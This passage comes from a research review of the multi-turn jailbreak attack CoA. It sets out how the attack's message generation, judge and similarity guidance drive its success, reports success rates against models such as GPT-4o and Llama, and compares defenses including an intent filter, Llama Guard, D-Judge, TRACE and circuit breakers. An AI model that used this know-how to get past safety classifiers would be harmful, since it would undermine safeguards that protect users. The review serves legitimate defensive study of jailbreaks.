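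One would expect this pattern if conversations stay near the subject but drift away from the harmful aim, a drift that a similarity score can miss. But CoA could not adjust its messages to GPT-oss-20B's replies in this test, so the result is little evidence of how well the score steers a live conversation.

### Message writing matters more than flow control

Zhang and colleagues tested which parts of an attack account for its success by separating message generation, refinement and flow control. Generation produces the messages in the conversation, refinement rewrites a message that has failed, and flow control decides whether to advance, retry, go back or stop. They started with Crescendo and replaced its generation method with that of each of the other attacks, then did the same for refinement and finally for flow control. Each attack targeted GPT-4o and could use up to 20 interactions.

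Replacing Crescendo's message generation lowered the success rate substantially, while changes to refinement and flow control had more moderate effects. Zhang and colleagues point out that Crescendo and X-Teaming, the two strongest attacks, generate each message in response to the conversation so far. The other three plan their messages in advance and revise them when something goes wrong.

This result is a problem for the 2024 version of CoA, whose main novelty is a flow-control rule, because such a rule cannot make up for a weak set of planned messages. The seed chain performed poorly without feedback in the 2024 paper, which is consistent with this.

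The swap test is still only indirect evidence about CoA's own rule. To make the parts interchangeable, Zhang and colleagues replaced CoA's backtracking with plain retries and removed its open-ended loop. They therefore tested, on one target model, whether similarity scores help decide when to advance or retry, but not whether stepping back helps. Li and colleagues' findings from experiments on a selection of multi-turn attacks are compatible with this result. Success depended more on how deliberately an attack's aim was organized across the turns than on matched increases in context length or the number of queries.

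These findings may not apply to the 2025 version, because it no longer plans its messages in advance. Neither *SEMA* nor Zhang and colleagues tested that version, and no one has checked its 83% in a comparable test with a fixed budget and several judges.

### Models that remain untested

GPT-5 is the newest model these studies tested with CoA. Zhang and colleagues caution that results on such commercial systems may reflect the safety classifiers and monitoring around a model as well as the model itself. The only Claude and Gemini models in the two CoA papers are Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash, both from 2024. None of the tests covers the strongest public models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4.

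The success rates of other attacks are not a reliable guide to how CoA would perform on a model it has not been tested on, because attacks can rank differently from one model to another. In a wider test by Zhang and colleagues, which left out CoA, Crescendo succeeded on 30.8% of requests against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and X-Teaming on 3.1%. Against DeepSeek-V3.2, X-Teaming succeeded on 73.0% and Crescendo on 64.8%.

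## Defenses tested in 2025 and 2026

The 2025 paper tested nine defenses, after the 2024 paper had tested none. Yang and colleagues proposed one of the nine, an intent filter that uses GPT-4o to label the user's conversation so far as safe or unsafe.

### The intent filter and eight other defenses

The filter cut the accusatorial style's average success rate across three target models from 86% to 17%, and the information-gathering style's from 91% to 18%. Each style still succeeded on between 14% and 22% of requests, depending on the model.

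These rates measure only the attacks that the filter misses. A filter that labeled every conversation unsafe would score a perfect 0%, and Yang and colleagues did not run theirs on harmless conversations to count false alarms. Because most conversations are not attacks, even a low false-alarm rate can block more harmless conversations than attacks. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is an attack, and a filter catches 80% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. Out of 100,000 conversations, it would stop 80 attacks and block 999 harmless conversations, or about 12 false alarms for each attack caught. Many of the users blocked would probably have legitimate questions about medicine, security or crime.

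The experiment also did not include an attacker that adapts to the filter. The paper doesn't specify whether the filter ran during each attack or on finished conversations. If it ran on finished conversations, the attack could not retry after a block, and the success rates against a live filter could be higher than 17% and 18%.

An appendix covers the other eight defenses. Its rates pool both questioning styles.

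| Defense | Applied to | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Qwen-plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% | 98% | 96% | 94% |
| Filter for improbable text | Messages | 100% | 98% | 96% | 94% |
| Filter for improbable text | Replies | 100% | 98% | 96% | 94% |
| Paraphrasing | Messages | 32% | 52% | 54% | 52% |
| Splitting words differently | Messages | 70% | 68% | 54% | 56% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | Messages | 30% | 38% | 40% | 34% |
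| OpenAI's moderation tool | Replies | 90% | 94% | 90% | 78% |
| Toxigen, a toxicity detector | Text | 98% | 98% | 96% | 94% |
| Llama Guard, a safety classifier | Replies | 30% | 36% | 44% | 30% |

(The undefended rate for GPT-4o mini is 98% here but 92% in the paper's main results.)

The filters for improbable text had no effect, which is unsurprising because CoA's messages are ordinary prose. OpenAI's moderation tool worked much better on these messages than on the target model's replies. This result is harder to explain, since the 2025 version is designed to keep its messages far in meaning from the forbidden request.

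The published figures are consistent with anything from a near tie between the intent filter and Llama Guard to a clear advantage for the filter. The filter's rates of 17% and 18% are for each style separately, so they don't show that it was about twice as good. If no request succeeded in both styles, the filter's pooled rates would be 32% on Llama 3.1, 36% on GPT-4o mini and 36% on GPT-4o, compared with 30%, 36% and 44% for Llama Guard. If the successes overlapped as much as possible, the filter's pooled rates would be 18%, 22% and 22%.

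### D-Judge: misleading the attacker's judge

Many automated attacks use a judge's scores to decide how to revise their messages. *D-Judge* (Gong, Wei and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) describes a defense that exploits this dependence. A small language model rewords every reply before it is sent, making it look more harmful to a judge while keeping the same information. A separate check accepts the rewrite only if it follows logically from the original and the original follows logically from it. If the check fails, the system tries again, up to five times.

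A harmless reply can then get a high score. The attacker model may base its next message on progress it hasn't made, or the attack may end because the judge has wrongly recorded a success. Gong and colleagues collected about 18,000 moderately harmful replies and generated several rewordings of each. They then trained the rewriter to favor rewordings that Llama Guard rated more likely to be unsafe.

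The defense distorts judges' scores, so the researchers measured success on the target's original reply at the point where the attack ended. With GPT-4o as the target and 159 HarmBench requests, CoA's success rate fell from 75.5% to 6.3%, or from 120 requests to 10. Crescendo's fell from 81.8% to 12.0%. Of the ten existing defenses in the comparison, ProAct worked best against CoA, lowering its success rate to 43.4%. ProAct also alters replies to make an attack stop early, but Crescendo still succeeded against it on 72.9% of requests.

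Gong and colleagues tested a form of CoA that differs somewhat from both published versions. They cite the 2025 paper, but they divided every attack into a planning stage and an updating stage, and the 2025 version doesn't plan its messages in advance. They also made all five attacks choose their moves by the judge's score, following the design of MT-JailBench, which several of them had helped to build. Both published versions of CoA choose moves by semantic similarity. The 6.3% therefore applies to a form of CoA that depends on the judge's score, which D-Judge distorts.

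The original 2024 version uses a judge only to detect success. D-Judge could still end such an attack early, since a reworded reply might cause the judge to report success wrongly. MT-JailBench found CoA's judge lenient, which should make this more likely. But early endings account for only part of D-Judge's effect. The defense reduced X-Teaming's success rate from 73.0% to 17.0%, and to 30.8% in a test without early endings. About three quarters of the reduction thus remained when the defense could only mislead the search for better messages.

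It is uncertain how much of that remaining effect would carry over to an attack guided by similarity. The rewriter learns to change how harmful a reply looks, while its topic stays the same. In the training data, the more harmful-looking rewrites had an average similarity of 0.85 to the originals, measured with a sentence-embedding model comparable to SimCSE. If similarity is the cosine of the angle between two texts' vectors, 0.85 corresponds to an angle of about 32°. A reply with a similarity of 0.50 to the forbidden request, or 60°, could then move anywhere between

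$$\cos(60^\circ + 32^\circ) \approx -0.03 \quad \text{and} \quad \cos(60^\circ - 32^\circ) \approx 0.88.$$

Typical shifts would be much smaller than these extremes, but even small shifts could matter. In one example from the 2025 paper, successive replies have similarity scores of 0.437, 0.497 and 0.527. Rewording the replies could plausibly reverse comparisons this close and misdirect the attack, though less reliably than it misleads a judge. The attacker model also reads the reworded replies when it revises a message, so the defense could affect those revisions too. Only a test of the original 2024 method could show the combined effect.

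Gong and colleagues expect D-Judge to work only against attacks that refine their messages by interacting with the defended system. Its effectiveness also varied with the attacker's judge. In further tests, X-Teaming succeeded against the defense 6.4% of the time with GPT-4o as the judge, but 25.3% and 34.8% of the time with two other judges. The CoA result comes only from tests with GPT-4o as the judge.

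The protection would lower answer quality and slow replies for ordinary users. On MT-Bench, where a language model grades answers in short conversations, GPT-4's average score fell from 8.99 to 8.34 out of 10. The rewrites may also have distorted the grader's scores, so the researchers added IFEval, which checks whether answers follow explicit instructions. Scores on IFEval fell by at most one percentage point. The rewriter takes 5.4 milliseconds per token and needs 1.5 attempts on average in ordinary use, which adds about four seconds to a 500-token reply.

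Neither benchmark tests whether a reply keeps the cautions that a user may need, and D-Judge's rewriter has instructions to remove them. People who reviewed a sample of 100 rewrites agreed with 90% of the approvals from the check on meaning, so about one approved rewrite in ten changed the amount of usable information.

### Does a defense need to see the whole conversation?

Li and colleagues argue that safety checks confined to one turn are "structurally insufficient" against multi-turn jailbreaks, because the attacker's aim may be visible only across the whole session. They classify both Crescendo and the 2025 version of CoA as attacks that a monitor can recognize only from the full session. They based this classification on reading the published methods and did not test any defenses.

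The argument is stronger for the user's messages than for the model's replies, because a successful reply should contain harmful material that a good enough check could catch without seeing the earlier conversation. Llama Guard's results on replies in the 2025 paper suggest that this works at least some of the time. But such a check has a harder task than the attack's own judge, because the judge is told the forbidden request.

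Defenses with access to the whole conversation can also fail. The D-Judge study compared several classifiers that assess each message and reply separately with two methods that track the conversation. One, the neural barrier function, represents the state of a dialogue as a list of numbers and blocks turns that it predicts will move that state into an unsafe region. The other, Temporal Context Awareness, adds up signs of risk from turn to turn.

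| Defense on GPT-4o | What it inspects | CoA | Crescendo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 75.5% | 81.8% |
| Llama Guard | Single messages and replies | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| WildGuard | Single messages and replies | 60.4% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3Guard | Single messages and replies | 54.1% | 54.7% |
| Neural barrier function | Whole conversation | 64.2% | 75.5% |
| Temporal Context Awareness | Whole conversation | 73.6% | 76.1% |

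Neither conversation-level method did better than Qwen3Guard against either attack. Qwen3Guard's ten-point lead over the neural barrier function against CoA is about as large as the 95% margin of error, but its 21-point lead against Crescendo is well beyond it. These results show that a good classifier can beat a weaker one that is given more of the conversation. They don't refute Li and colleagues, whose argument is about what information a monitor needs, not how well it uses that information.

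Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) ran a second test in *TRACE*, using 120 requests and Llama 3.1 8B as the target. They gave Llama Guard the full conversation and told it to consider where the user's requests were heading. CoA's success rate fell only from 98.3% to 94.2%, while Crescendo's fell from 74.2% to 49.1%. The neural barrier function left CoA's rate at 87.4% and Crescendo's at 60.0%, even though its developers had trained it partly on Crescendo conversations.

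Llama Guard appears strong against CoA in the 2025 paper but nearly useless in this test. The two studies used different targets and requests, and perhaps different rules for what happens after a block. Miah and colleagues replaced each flagged reply with a refusal and let the attack continue, with three parallel conversations of up to ten iterations each. They also scored each attack with its own judge. If CoA's judge was as lenient here as in MT-JailBench, some of its recorded successes were replies with little harmful content, which Llama Guard would have been right to let through.

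The version of CoA is unclear in this study too. Miah and colleagues cite the 2025 paper, but their attacks begin with a chain of messages written in advance, as in the 2024 version.

### Changing how the model responds

TRACE, the defense that Miah and colleagues developed, trains the target model to assess the conversation before each reply, without showing the user the assessment. The model first lists any signs of manipulation. It then separately scores an innocent and a hostile interpretation of the user's requests from 1 to 10, and rates the overall risk from 1 to 5. The risk rating determines whether the model answers fully, answers with limits or declines.

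The study compared TRACE with defenses that change the prompt or the model's training. It also measured how often each defended model fully answered harmless requests on sensitive subjects, which the 2025 paper did not do for its intent filter.

| Defense on Llama 3.1 8B | CoA | Crescendo | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.3% | 74.2% | 93.0% |
| Self-Reminder (safety instructions added to the prompt) | 70.8% | 25.8% | 61.1% |
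| X-Guard (training on multi-turn attacks) | 79.2% | 28.3% | 87.5% |
| Red-Queen-Guard (training on multi-turn attacks) | 45.8% | 20.8% | 78.8% |
| STAIR (training to reason about safety) | 42.5% | 10.0% | 53.1% |
| TRACE | 21.7% | 14.2% | 93.3% |

TRACE reduced CoA's success rate by more than any other defense in the study, without making the model refuse more harmless requests. Crescendo's success rate was four points lower against STAIR than against TRACE, which is well within the margin of error for 120 requests. STAIR also left almost half of the harmless requests without a full answer. Self-Reminder was far more effective against Crescendo than against CoA, so a defense's success against one multi-turn attack does not reliably predict its success against another.

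Part of TRACE's advantage may come from training on conversations from both CoA and Crescendo, although the test used different harmful requests. Two attacks missing from its training data provide better evidence that it generalizes. The success rate of Foot-in-the-Door fell from 80.8% to 20.0%, and that of an attack based on analogies fell from 48.3% to 19.2%. The same training also reduced success rates on a second model, Qwen3 8B, from 93.3% to 25.0% for CoA and from 89.2% to 14.2% for Crescendo.

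The test of harmless requests also has a gap because it used single prompts. A long, legitimate conversation about a sensitive subject could resemble a gradual attack in ways that a single prompt cannot. However, Miah and colleagues found that TRACE reported almost no signs of manipulation in ordinary multi-turn conversations. In attacks, it reported such signs in 4% of first turns and 85% of seventh turns. The assessment uses about 250 extra tokens per turn in ordinary conversations and about 520 during attacks.

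Circuit breakers disrupt the model's internal representations that lead to harmful output. They require access to the model's weights, so an outside company using a closed model cannot add them. Gong and colleagues tested them on Llama 3 8B, alone and together with D-Judge.

| Defense on Llama 3 8B | CoA | Crescendo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.5% | 61.0% |
| Circuit breakers | 23.4% | 18.9% |
| D-Judge | 14.5% | 9.4% |
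| Both | 5.7% | 1.9% |

The combination did better than either defense alone, which makes sense because circuit breakers make a harmful reply less likely, and D-Judge makes it harder for the attack to find messages that would produce one. But the judge's score guided both attacks, as in the GPT-4o test, so D-Judge's share of the improvement may not carry over to the published versions of CoA.
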